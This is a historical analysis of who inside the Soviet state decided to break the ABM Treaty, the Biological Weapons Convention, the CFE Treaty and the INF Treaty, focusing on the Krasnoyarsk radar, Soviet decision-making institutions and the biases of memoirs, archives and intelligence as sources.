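# How Soviet and Russian Arms Control Violations Were Decided

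## What were the violations, and what would show who decided them?

Between the 1970s and the 2010s the Soviet Union, and later Russia, broke or evaded several arms control agreements it had signed. The best-known cases concern a radar in Siberia, a secret biological weapons programme, the way the Soviet army counted its tanks and guns in Europe, and a ground-launched cruise missile. Governments have mostly argued over whether Moscow broke its word. It is harder to establish who inside the state decided to break it, and the accounts in memoirs, archives and outside analyses conflict. The answer has some practical use for anyone drafting a new agreement, on weapons or on artificial intelligence, who has to guess which people on the other side might break it.

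### The four treaties

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It was meant to slow the missile race by limiting missile defences, because a country that cannot shield itself from retaliation has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less reason to add warheads. Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each side from building a defence of its whole territory or laying the base for one. Large radars were hard to regulate because a radar that warns of an attack can look much like one that guides interceptors. Article VI(b) therefore confined new early-warning radars to the edge of the country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one deep inland, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk.

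The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, banned an entire category of weapon. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful uses. Work on dangerous microbes is legal if it serves protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a state is in breach depends on purpose and quantity, which outsiders find hard to see. The convention has no inspectorate, but a state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union joined while it had an offensive programme, whose existence Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, confirmed in April 1992. The U.S. State Department assesses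 in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) that Russia absorbed the programme and never dismantled it. Russia's yearly declarations on its biodefence work have consistently reported nothing new.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and not to produce or flight-test new ones. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal. The breach at issue is the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. Washington said that it could fly further than the treaty allowed, which Russian officials denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional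 Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It capped the heavy weapons each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. RFE/RL lists the limits for each bloc as 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. A dispute arose because the Soviet high command had reassigned thousands of these weapons to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units, which it then described as outside the treaty. The treaty had not yet entered into force, so it is debatable whether this was legally a violation, but several other signatories thought it serious enough to hold up ratification.

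### Rival explanations

A treaty binds a state, and the official terms for compliance do not distinguish a scheme by the head of government from one by a factory director. The U.S. State Department uses "violation" for any act or omission by a member state that the United States has determined to be contrary to that state's obligations, and "compliance concern" where the facts or the law remain uncertain.

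Central choice means that top leaders ordered or approved an act knowing that it broke a treaty. Many American conservatives took this for granted in the 1980s. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican on the Select Committee on Intelligence, wrote of "Moscow's cynical approach". Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos National Laboratory made a more measured argument in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, which held that Soviet leaders regarded arms control as an element of military strategy and had tried since the 1940s to use it against American advantages. Such leaders might well abandon a treaty once it no longer served their interests. But a government can sign treaties for self-interested reasons and still keep them, and an argument about general attitudes cannot establish that anyone in the Politburo, the small Communist Party committee that was the highest authority in the Soviet Union,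 made a particular decision.

Military-industrial momentum means that a programme continues because the armed services, the ministries and the design bureaus (the state organisations that designed weapons) want it and nobody with authority stops it. A breach can happen without anyone intending it. A main theme of *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, a historical study, is the military-industrial complex's power to drive decisions without much thought for the political consequences in the years before the 1987 treaty. Podvig reached a similar view in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), using documents on the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. Some Soviet leaders worried that new defences would be destabilising, but this played almost no part in what the defence industry proposed, because the industry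 did not normally consider such things. Neither study is based on a treaty violation, so they show that the mechanism existed but not how often it produced breaches.

A third account is that leaders or diplomats acted in good faith on what their own officials had told them. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, leaned towards this account in October 1989, when he publicly admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty. *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported him saying that the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station". He had been foreign minister for all four years, so this explanation served his own interests.

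The accounts overlap. Deception of leaders often goes together with momentum, because officers who want a programme to survive have a strong reason to mislead the one person who could stop it. Deception of diplomats fits central choice just as well, because a leader who has approved a breach may prefer negotiators who sincerely believe the cover story, the false or partial explanation meant for other states. Evidence that Moscow's diplomats did not know about a violation therefore reveals very little about who decided it unless we also know who kept the information from them.

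### Starting a programme and continuing it

The decision to start a prohibited programme may have a different explanation from later decisions by leaders who knew of the breach and kept, hid or defended the programme. Four men led the Soviet Union between the beginnings of the Krasnoyarsk radar and Shevardnadze's admission that it was a violation, and what one of them approved is poor evidence of what another wanted. A leader who would never have begun a forbidden project may still keep it, because ending it means writing off the money and admitting the breach to the other side.

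Attitudes can change quickly, as they did over Skif, a spacecraft meant to carry an anti-satellite laser, though the project was not one of the violations. Podvig reconstructs its history. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved a large package of missile defence and space weapons research that the defence industry had put together. The industry received orders to fly a Skif mock-up as early as 1986. In October 1986 Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik and disagreed over testing missile defences in space. The Soviet leadership then seems to have looked harder at its own tests. By February 1987 officials had cancelled the onboard experiments that most resembled weapons trials. The Politburo cleared the launch at the last moment that May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September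 all work on its successor had stopped.

So within about two years, all under Gorbachev, the project went from a central part of Soviet strategy to an obstacle to Soviet diplomacy. A historian who had only the 1985 decision would conclude that Gorbachev wanted weapons in orbit, while one who had only the 1987 record would conclude that he was reining in his industry.

### The evidence and its biases

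Memoirs are often the only source for what officials said to each other in private. The most useful in English is *The Big Five* (1995) by Aleksandr Savelyev and Lieutenant General Nikolai Detinov, named after the Politburo commission that supervised arms talks. According to its AbeBooks listing, the book rests mainly on their own experience of decisions from 1969 to the end of 1991. Participants know a great deal, but they have careers and institutions to defend, and they can blame a bad decision on a colleague who has since died. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, complained in his memoirs that Gorbachev made sudden compromises without consulting the experts, a group that included Dobrynin. Memoirs also contradict each other. Podvig notes that Soviet officials usually insist they saw the limits of Reagan's programme early on, while admitting that it caused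 the leadership serious concern.

Dated documents from the time cannot be adjusted afterwards to suit how things turned out. The main collection outside Russia belonged to Vitaly Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence industry department from 1974 to 1990. The catalogue of the Hoover Institution's *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists twenty boxes of memoranda, reports, negotiating directives and diaries. But Kataev kept only what crossed his desk and seemed worth keeping, so the files may contain no trace of a conversation between two Politburo members that he did not attend. An internal paper can also repeat a cover story if its author had heard nothing else.

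Defectors matter most in the biological case, where a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant from outside. A scientist who leaves a secret programme can describe what he worked on, who his superiors were and what they told him to say to visitors. His account of who approved the programme at the top is weaker evidence, because people in secret programmes learn only what they need to know. He also has some incentive to sound important to the government that takes him in, and that government chooses which parts of his account to publish.

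Foreign intelligence reaches the public mostly through accusations. The U.S. State Department's compliance report relies on evidence from the intelligence agencies and puts some findings in secret annexes, so readers often cannot check its reasoning. The report also covers American conduct, and for 2024 it found the United States in compliance with all of its obligations. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised an earlier edition for blaming others while offering little evidence. An accuser with a stake in the matter can still be right. Washington formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in January 1984, eight years before Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence.

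Analysts can also work from the hardware itself, such as where a radar stands, how far a missile flew and which units received it. This is usually the best evidence that a breach occurred but the worst evidence of why. In the 1980s an American press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, described experts who inferred from a Siberian radar's position and direction that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence. They were right about the breach, but Shevardnadze later said the site was chosen for convenience and cost. If he was telling the truth, the experts had misread the motive.

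### What would settle it

The best evidence would be a dated document showing that a leader knew what a programme was and knew that it broke the treaty. A signature alone shows neither. The July 1985 package grouped a long list of projects under two umbrella programmes, one of which included nearly every launcher and satellite the Soviet Union then had under way. Whoever approved the package also approved Skif, perhaps without considering it. Similarly, if a cruise missile's designers had certified its range as under 500 kilometres, a president's signature on the order would be as consistent with his being misled as with his cheating.

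Minutes showing that someone raised the treaty and the leader overruled him would be close to proof of central choice. So would instructions to prepare a cover story before construction or testing began, because people do not usually plan a lie about something they believe to be legal. Evidence that a leader demanded explanations from his own officials after a foreign complaint, or halted the work once he understood it, would count against central choice, at least in the decision to start the violation. Open conflict between a leader and his commanders would count against it in the decision to continue. In the CFE dispute, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Gorbachev ordered the chief of the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning and command body, to settle the matter while the defence minister firmly opposed giving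 way.

Motive is much weaker evidence, though writers on the 9M729 have had to rely on it. According to a summary in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, the Russian defence minister Sergei Ivanov had sounded out his American counterpart by early 2005 about a possible Russian withdrawal from the INF Treaty. That is good evidence that people near the top disliked the treaty, but not that anyone ordered a violation, and a government that raises withdrawal is at least considering the legal way out. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the veteran arms control analyst Michael Krepon guessed that the General Staff wanted back what Gorbachev had given away and that Vladimir Putin agreed, but he called this assessment speculative.

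Three dates would test the claim that officials misled their leaders: when the breach first appeared in an internal paper, when that paper or its substance reached the leader, and when the leader or his diplomats next denied the breach in public. A denial made after the leader had the information was a lie, while an earlier one may have been honest. Kataev conceded in a note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI(b), almost three years before Moscow admitted it. Whether any denial in between was a lie depends largely on who read the note.

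Momentum is the hardest explanation to prove, partly because it requires showing that nobody stopped the programme. The best support would be a full run of papers from the ministries and the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinated weapons development, in which a project moves from stage to stage with no mention of the treaty. A record of top leaders considering the treaty and renewing the project anyway would refute this explanation. Few such runs are open to historians. According to the U.S. State Department, Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet biological weapons programme. With so many records closed, failing to find an order from the top is weak evidence that none existed, and a central decision can look like momentum. Even open archives have such gaps. Podvig found that Skif ended without any formal decision to terminate it.

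## Who made arms control decisions in the Soviet Union?

The Politburo made the final decisions on both treaties and weapons, but different officials prepared the two kinds of decision. One group wrote Soviet positions for arms control talks, and another drafted the orders for new missiles, radars and satellites. The armed forces and the defence industry had people in both groups. The Foreign Ministry, which had to answer for Soviet conduct abroad, had people only in the first, so work on a weapon could be well advanced before diplomats heard of it.

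### From the delegation to the Politburo and back

The Politburo set up the Big Five commission in 1969, the year the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the United States began. In *The Big Five*, Savel'yev and Detinov (1995) call the commission's working body the Five. Other writers call it the Little Five, including the American research organisation CNA (2024), which uses it as a reference point for judging Russia's present arrangements.

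*Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, by Yuri Nazarkin, gives a diplomat's view of the same decision-making system. From April 1989, Nazarkin led the Soviet delegation in the talks that produced the treaty, known as START, which cut long-range nuclear weapons and which the American and Soviet presidents signed in July 1991. He refers readers to Savel'yev and Detinov for the details, which is a point in favor of their book, since Detinov was a general and Nazarkin had complaints about the military.

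When the Americans raised something outside the Soviet delegation's instructions, its head cabled Moscow and waited. A participant in the first round of SALT recalled in WGBH's *The SALT I negotiations* that both delegations held back their answers until they had consulted their capitals. In Moscow, officials from five institutions worked on a reply: the party's Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry (mainly the General Staff), the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) and the KGB, the state security service. Nazarkin counts three levels in this system and found that agreement at home was as hard to reach as agreement with the Americans. Disputes that the working officials could not settle went up to the Big Five. Ministers or the top leadership approved the finished instruction before Moscow sent it to the delegation.

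The head of the delegation had little freedom after that. Nazarkin once discussed a possible compromise on sea-launched cruise missiles with his American counterpart, Richard Burt, and both men treated the conversation as thinking aloud. It leaked to the New York Times, and Moscow reprimanded Nazarkin for departing from his instructions. The two governments later settled the question along the lines he had discussed.

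### What each institution wanted

The General Staff tried to shape treaties to fit the weapons it had or expected to have. In the START talks it wanted the limits on air-launched cruise missiles to cover those with ranges above 600 kilometres, because Soviet interceptor aircraft could engage a bomber at up to about that distance. The Americans proposed 1,500, then 1,000, then 800. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, and Shevardnadze refused any increase, and in May 1990 the Americans accepted 600. A year later the Americans were trying to define a "new type" of missile so that a mobile missile then in development would count as an existing one. Soviet experts guessed the purpose and kept the missile outside the definition.

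Diplomats were more inclined to consider how the other side would see a demand. In the late 1980s Moscow insisted on a legal promise that neither country would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, which delayed START. Nazarkin thought it absurd to sign one treaty promising not to withdraw from another. He did not know who had come up with the idea but suspected military and industrial officials, who might have thought ten years was long enough to find a way through an American missile shield. When he met Shevardnadze in February 1986, he proposed a political statement instead. The minister took notes and did not respond. The proposal became Soviet policy in September 1989, after Nazarkin had been put in charge of the delegation.

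The defence industry could present its views through the VPK and the Central Committee secretary responsible for defence. By 1990 the secretary was Oleg Baklanov, who opposed START altogether. On 30 March 1990 Nazarkin attended a meeting of the Big Five that was supposed to settle how to count the nuclear weapons on bombers, but it turned into an argument about whether the Soviet Union needed the treaty at all. The members agreed on compromise instructions, but Baklanov sent Gorbachev a separate opinion that START would damage Soviet security. A few days later the Washington Post published an article emphasising Soviet concessions, which Baklanov cited as proof that the treaty served only the Americans. Gorbachev overruled him. In August 1991 Baklanov joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev.

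The KGB's aims are the hardest to make out, because Nazarkin lists it among the five without describing anything it asked for.

An institution that lost an argument in the Big Five could therefore take its case to the leader, and on START Gorbachev had to rule on the objection himself. Officials could not use this procedure to object to something they did not know about.

The delegation could also receive instructions without the reasons for them. In October 1990 Nazarkin had orders to secure the right to build new silos for heavy missiles in place of those that the treaty would eliminate. The military had not explained why, so when Burt asked, Nazarkin offered his own guess that the General Staff feared losing the silos in Kazakhstan, where an anti-nuclear movement was growing. Burt accepted this, and so did the ministers. Within days the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was in Moscow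 and asked the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, why he wanted to replace the silos. Yazov, who did not have his arms control experts with him, said there was no such plan. Cheney went home and alleged that the Russians had deceived the secretary of state. Yazov was right that no plan existed, but his own staff had asked for the option, and the two governments had to exchange formal letters to clear the matter up. An outsider could easily have thought that Soviet leaders had agreed to lie.

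*Gorbachev and the Military Managing National Security Policy* (1987) describes how Gorbachev gave civilian advisers a larger role and created an arms control sector in the Central Committee's International Department to check military advice. He put a senior military expert in charge of the sector, presumably because few civilians knew enough to do the job.

### What the diplomats were allowed to know

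During the first round of SALT, Nikolai Ogarkov, then a general on the Soviet delegation and later a marshal and chief of the General Staff, reportedly asked an American delegate in private not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians on the delegation. People often tell this well-known story without naming the American, and it is weak evidence. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout SALT, gave better testimony.

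At a 1994 reunion of American and Soviet officials, transcribed by Savranskaya and Welch in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, Dobrynin said, "All we knew about nuclear war we knew from American sources." He had heard only that Soviet military doctrine was defensive, and he did not know whether Soviet missiles could destroy the American force in a first strike. By his account, the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear arms during the talks. It waited for the Americans to give one, then agreed or adjusted it slightly. Even the names of the weapons were American. Dobrynin said that Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, was similarly uninformed. Kornienko took part in the Five and seems to have known only slightly more.

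Dobrynin was entertaining his audience and admitted to some exaggeration. He also had an interest in presenting Soviet diplomats as honest men whom the generals kept uninformed. But this kind of secrecy went beyond weapons and could exclude a member of the Politburo. *The Crisis That Didn't Erupt*, by the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky, describes an agreement of October 1982 to station two Soviet air defence regiments in Syria. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, negotiated it alone with President Hafez al-Asad. Andrei Gromyko had been foreign minister for 25 years and sat in the Politburo with Ustinov, but nobody told him what the agreement contained. The first troops landed in January 1983. By July Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, was telling the Politburo that the deployment was a mistake and that the country had walked into a trap.

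The Foreign Ministry sometimes learned of secrets kept from it. When the KGB and military intelligence began a worldwide search in 1981 for signs of an American surprise attack, the ministry received no cables about it, but diplomats found out because intelligence officers in the embassies complained about having to go out at night to check whether government windows were lit. The military did not exclude the ministry from everything, either. Grinevsky reports that the ministry argued strongly against a nuclear strike on Israel's Dimona reactor, a strike that the General Staff discussed in June 1983.

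The secrecy also seems to have eased with time. Dobrynin was talking about the 1970s, but a decade later Nazarkin's delegation had military experts working on detailed rules for inspections and data exchanges, and he could discuss the Soviet missile force with some confidence. A diplomat's ignorance is therefore easier to believe in a case from the 1970s than in one from 1990.

### How the state ordered a weapon

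A new weapon usually began as a proposal from a design bureau, which belonged to an industrial ministry with its own reasons for wanting the work. The two most relevant ministries here are the Ministry of General Machine Building and the Ministry of Radio Industry. The first, despite its name, developed and produced missiles and spacecraft. The second handled missile defence, command systems and early-warning systems such as the Krasnoyarsk radar.

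The VPK, which coordinated the ministries, could appoint commissions of scientists, officers and industrialists to examine a technical question. The defence industry department of the Central Committee, where Kataev worked, followed the same projects for the party. The largest questions could go to the Defence Council, a small body of political and military leaders. Finally, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued a joint decree for each major programme, which assigned the work to ministries and set dates for designs and tests.

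Soviet leaders sometimes approved a project by decree after a ministry had already started work on it. Dates collected by Podvig show that the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration version of Skif, the laser spacecraft, on 27 August 1984, and that the joint decree approving the programme's new direction followed on 24 December. A decree could also come very fast in response to American weapons work. The United States tested an air-launched anti-satellite missile for the second time on 13 November 1984, and two weeks later Moscow approved Kontakt, a similar weapon for the MiG-31 fighter. The defence industry could simply argue, as it often had, that the Soviet Union must have what the United States had.

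### Ustinov and the power of industry

Ustinov spent 35 years getting factories to build weapons for the armed forces before he represented them in the Politburo. Stalin made him head of armaments production in 1941, when he was 32. He became the VPK's first chairman in 1957 and the Central Committee secretary for defence in 1965, and in that post he chaired the Big Five when it started work. In 1976 he became a full member of the Politburo and, within weeks, defence minister. He held both positions until he died in December 1984.

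General Makhmut Gareev said that Ustinov's appointment meant the armed forces had been "taken over by the enemy". Gareev was one of about twenty former Soviet officers and officials whom the Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a two-volume study finished in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The interviewees included Marshal Akhromeyev, General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, and General Igor Illarionov, an assistant to Ustinov. BDM also interviewed people on the other side of the argument, such as Kataev and Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the missile ministry's main research institute.

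BDM concluded from their testimony that American analysts had underestimated the defence industry. Industry delivered more weapons than the armed services requested and built some that they did not want. Design bureaus produced several missiles for the same purpose, which BDM called an internal arms race. When somebody proposed building fewer, industrial officials objected that people would lose their jobs. The Defence Ministry and the Defence Council mostly approved what the heads of the military industries preferred. Illarionov remembered a meeting in July 1969 at which the Defence Council had to choose between two new intercontinental missiles and ordered both.

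Weak leadership made this easier. In their joint memoir, Kornienko and Akhromeyev recalled Politburo meetings in Brezhnev's last years at which old and tired men approved important papers with hardly any discussion. Akhromeyev judged that Brezhnev had stopped doing serious work by 1976. The BDM analysts thought that decisions about strategic missiles had passed to the people who built them.

Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not convinced that industry had determined the size of the Soviet arsenal. Caution is reasonable because many of the interviewees were officers with a long-standing grudge against the industrialists, and they were speaking around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, when it was convenient to blame someone else for the missiles. The study also deals mainly with how many weapons the country built and how it planned to use them. An industry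 that could sell the army unwanted missiles might also have been able to get a treaty-breaking project past the Politburo, but these interviews do not establish that it did.

Ustinov complicates any theory that sets industry against the leadership, because he belonged to both. If he approved a project that broke a treaty, it would be hard to say whether he was making a central decision as a Politburo member or protecting his industry as a former armaments minister. He did not always get his way, though. When some generals, with his support, suggested sending Soviet troops to protect the missiles in Syria, Ogarkov pointed out that Turkey and the American fleet could cut them off. Andropov and Gromyko agreed with Ogarkov, and Ustinov dropped the idea.

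Ustinov was more successful at imposing silence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Grinevsky writes, he told his colleagues to say nothing because the Americans could not prove it. Andropov was in hospital and told them to sort it out without him. Gromyko did not argue, so Ustinov's choice became the government's position, and the state news agency published a denial that soon fell apart.

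### Bargaining over the answer to Star Wars

The Soviet response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is the best documented example of how these institutions dealt with one another. After Reagan's speech of March 1983, the VPK appointed a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to study laser and particle-beam weapons. It reported that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The military's own studies reached similarly sceptical conclusions. But the internal reports recommended further research, and Podvig suggests that this recommendation helped the defence industry argue for a programme to match the American one.

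In July 1985 the leadership approved a package that gave each of the two ministries its own programme. The Ministry of Radio Industry received D-20, for ground-based missile defence, and the Ministry of General Machine Building received SK-1000, for space-based and anti-satellite weapons. This division left room for duplication. A Radio Industry bureau had been the main developer of the existing anti-satellite system, IS, so General Machine Building got Naryad-V, a new interceptor that used a similar principle but would be completely under its control. Most of the projects already existed, and Podvig thinks the ministry bundled them with the anti-SDI work to make their funding safer.

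The decree committed the political leaders to research that would make a missile defence possible by 1995, but not to deploying one. The leaders who doubted the whole course had no alternative plan to present to the Politburo.

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended, the Politburo asked the military and industry for ways to defeat an American missile shield rather than copy it. The resulting proposals reached the Defence Council in July 1987, and each ministry again had its own programme. The Ministry of General Machine Building would help missiles get through a shield, and the Ministry of Radio Industry would attack the satellites. Most of this work used proven technology, and much of it was planned in case arms talks failed. Gorbachev could now pursue reductions without first stopping the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the ministries still had projects. Podvig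 considers this an important reason why the Soviet Union could drop the issue in late 1987.

The Foreign Ministry did worse when it tried to stop a weapon by itself. The Soviet Union had promised in 1983 not to test anti-satellite weapons, and in 1989 and 1990 the ministry tried several times to cancel IS-MU, an upgrade of the old IS system, because cancelling it would help at the talks. The industry replied that the country might need IS-MU to destroy American satellites, or could trade it away later. No treaty banned IS-MU, and it entered service in April 1991 despite the ministry's open opposition.

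### Who checked a weapon against a treaty?

Neither Nazarkin nor Podvig describes an office that had to confirm that new weapons complied with treaties before a decree went to the leadership. The VPK, the Defence Ministry and the Central Committee's defence officials worked on both negotiations and weapons, so they were best placed to notice a conflict but had the most to lose from pointing it out. The system was much better at protecting weapons from treaty limits, because officers and industrialists helped draft the treaties' definitions before anyone signed.

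Some programmes stayed within the rules. Podvig judges that the A-135 system defending Moscow complied with the ABM Treaty. But the July 1985 package also contained a system called S-550, which the designers meant to be mobile, or at least movable, and expected to flight-test in 1990. Article V of the treaty bans developing, testing or deploying mobile land-based missile defences. S-550 grew out of an earlier system, S-225, whose relocatable radars had already featured in American accusations. Podvig's account of the decision mentions no objection on treaty grounds. S-550 was not among the anti-SDI projects that reached flight tests by 1990, so it may never have become a violation, but the leaders had approved a schedule that would probably have led to one.

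When officials did compare Soviet weapons with Soviet obligations, it was sometimes because the Americans had complained. Kataev kept an internal memorandum on "the actual situation" that officials prepared in 1985, after Washington questioned Soviet compliance. It describes secret laser and anti-satellite work candidly enough that Podvig uses it as a main source for the dates of the decrees. Another memorandum, from December 1986, responds to information that Robert Gates of the CIA had presented in November. Someone in Moscow could describe these programmes accurately, but by then the ministries already had their decrees and schedules.

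## Who chose the site of the Krasnoyarsk radar?

Colonel General Yuri Votintsev commanded the Soviet missile and space defence troops from 1967 to 1986, and his men would have operated the early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk. By his account, his officers rejected the site before construction began because it would be a gross violation of the ABM Treaty, and Ustinov threatened to dismiss anyone who kept objecting. Savel'yev and Detinov also attributed the choice to Ustinov and the General Staff, but described it as a decision about cost.

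The Krasnoyarsk radar stood well to the north of Krasnoyarsk, near the town of Yeniseysk, and Russian writers usually call it the Yeniseysk radar. American intelligence called it Abalakovo, after a smaller settlement nearby.

### What a warning radar does

A warning radar has to find small warheads thousands of kilometres away and track many of them at once. An ordinary radar points its beam by turning the antenna, but a phased-array radar has a fixed, flat face covered with small antenna elements, and a computer steers the beam by shifting the timing of the signal at each element. The beam can jump across the sky almost instantly, so one radar can search a wide sector while tracking the objects it has already found.

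The Daryal was the main Soviet radar model for the 1980s. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a transmitter and a receiver in separate buildings, 0.5 to 1.5 kilometres apart. The transmitter's face measures about 30 by 40 metres and the receiver's about 80 by 80. Together they cover a sector of roughly 110 degrees.

All this equipment gives a government a few more minutes of warning. Podvig estimates that a submarine-launched missile takes 17 to 22 minutes to reach Moscow. Leaders who learn of an attack early enough may be able to launch their own missiles before it destroys them.

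### The plan of September 1979

By 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty, the Soviet radio industry had presented a draft design for an integrated warning system. Satellites would spot the flame of a missile just after launch. Over-the-horizon radars would detect launches on American territory by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere. Large line-of-sight radars would then pick up the approaching warheads and measure their paths more accurately than a satellite could, which would help the leadership judge the size of the attack. The designers also wanted these radars to track satellites.

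A decree of 14 April 1975 ordered the first two Daryal radars, one at Pechora in northern Russia and one at Gabala in Azerbaijan. The Pechora radar faces almost due north and the Gabala radar south-south-east, towards Iran. Both sites complied with the treaty. In 1976 and 1977, planners drew up the next stage around four places that already had older radars: Balkhash in Kazakhstan, Mishelevka near Irkutsk, Skrunda in Latvia and Mukachevo in Ukraine. Podvig mentions no new north-eastern site in that early plan.

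In September 1979 the government approved a larger plan that included a Daryal near Yeniseysk. A joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, dated 3 September, ordered a new generation of warning satellites, and the radar plan probably came out of the same round of decisions. *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* (Gavrilin 2008), a history by a veteran developer of these systems, dates the order for the Krasnoyarsk radar to the 1980s, perhaps because the orders for individual radars followed the general plan. The Yeniseysk radar faced north-east across Siberia, whereas the other six Daryals, judging by the directions Podvig lists, all faced outward over a fairly close border.

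Votintsev's service wanted a north-eastern radar because it expected the United States to station submarines off the American west coast with Trident missiles that could reach the whole of the Soviet Union. The new radar would have completed the ring of coverage around the country. Podvig thinks the gap was not a serious problem. The only American missiles that could exploit it were the C-4s on Trident submarines in the Pacific, which could not destroy hardened targets such as missile silos and so were unlikely to be used in a surprise first strike. But he was judging the gap that Russia inherited, and Votintsev's staff had to plan for the missiles they expected in the future, including the more accurate Trident II.

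Even so, Podvig's wider argument weakens the case for haste. He finds that, whatever the official goal, Soviet planners did not need complete coverage in practice, only the ability to detect an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate. By that standard, the Soviet Union could have waited a few years to cover the north-east with a lawful radar.

### The border rule and its exception

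Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allowed each side to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Podvig cites the rule as Article VI(a), but that paragraph forbade each side to give radars and missiles outside its permitted defences the ability to counter strategic missiles.

The two dangers are related because a radar that can warn of an attack can also help defend against it. Battle management means tracking incoming warheads precisely enough to assign interceptors to them. On 28 July 1970, during the negotiations, the American delegation said that the Soviet Union's existing warning radars, which NATO called Hen House, had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the collection of documents that accompanies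 the treaty, records the remark.

Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that the border rule was meant to stop warning radars from contributing to a defence of the interior. A coastal radar facing the sea can't track a warhead once it has passed on its way to an inland target. A radar in the middle of the country, looking across home territory, could follow the same warhead for much longer. The rule did little to hinder a programme meant only for warning, because a radar at the edge also detects a missile sooner. According to Podvig, the large radar near Moscow would detect a missile from the North Atlantic two to four minutes later than the one in Latvia.

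The exception is in Agreed Statement F, which the heads of the two delegations initialled on 26 May 1972. It limited phased-array radars to a "potential" (average emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres) of three million. A transmitter the size of a Daryal's, about 1,200 square metres, would reach that limit at 2,500 watts, roughly what an electric kettle uses, so any radar built to detect warheads thousands of kilometres away far exceeded it. The statement exempted radars that the treaty allowed elsewhere, radars for "tracking objects in outer space", and radars that either side used to verify the other's compliance.

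Whether a radar qualified as a space tracker therefore depended on its purpose, and the same radar could both track satellites and warn of missile attack. Gavrilin records that the Soviet centre for monitoring space began to receive data from the warning radars in 1974. The centre's catalogue of satellites helped the warning system avoid false alarms, because operators could recognise an old satellite falling out of orbit. A Daryal at Yeniseysk would certainly have tracked satellites. For this reason, Michael Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk, called the cover story "not entirely false".

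The legal defence was still poor. Agreed Statement F lifted only the limit on power, and Article VI(b) applied to any new early-warning radar, whatever else the radar did. To use the exemption, Moscow had to maintain that the Krasnoyarsk radar was not for early warning. Podvig rejects that claim because the radar was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

### Norilsk or Yeniseysk

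Specialists normally chose the sites. According to Gavrilin, a main directorate of the Defence Ministry acted as the customer for all missile and space defence systems, and from 1963 a special office under it handled site selection, crew training and equipment delivery. The site of the north-eastern radar was decided at a much higher level.

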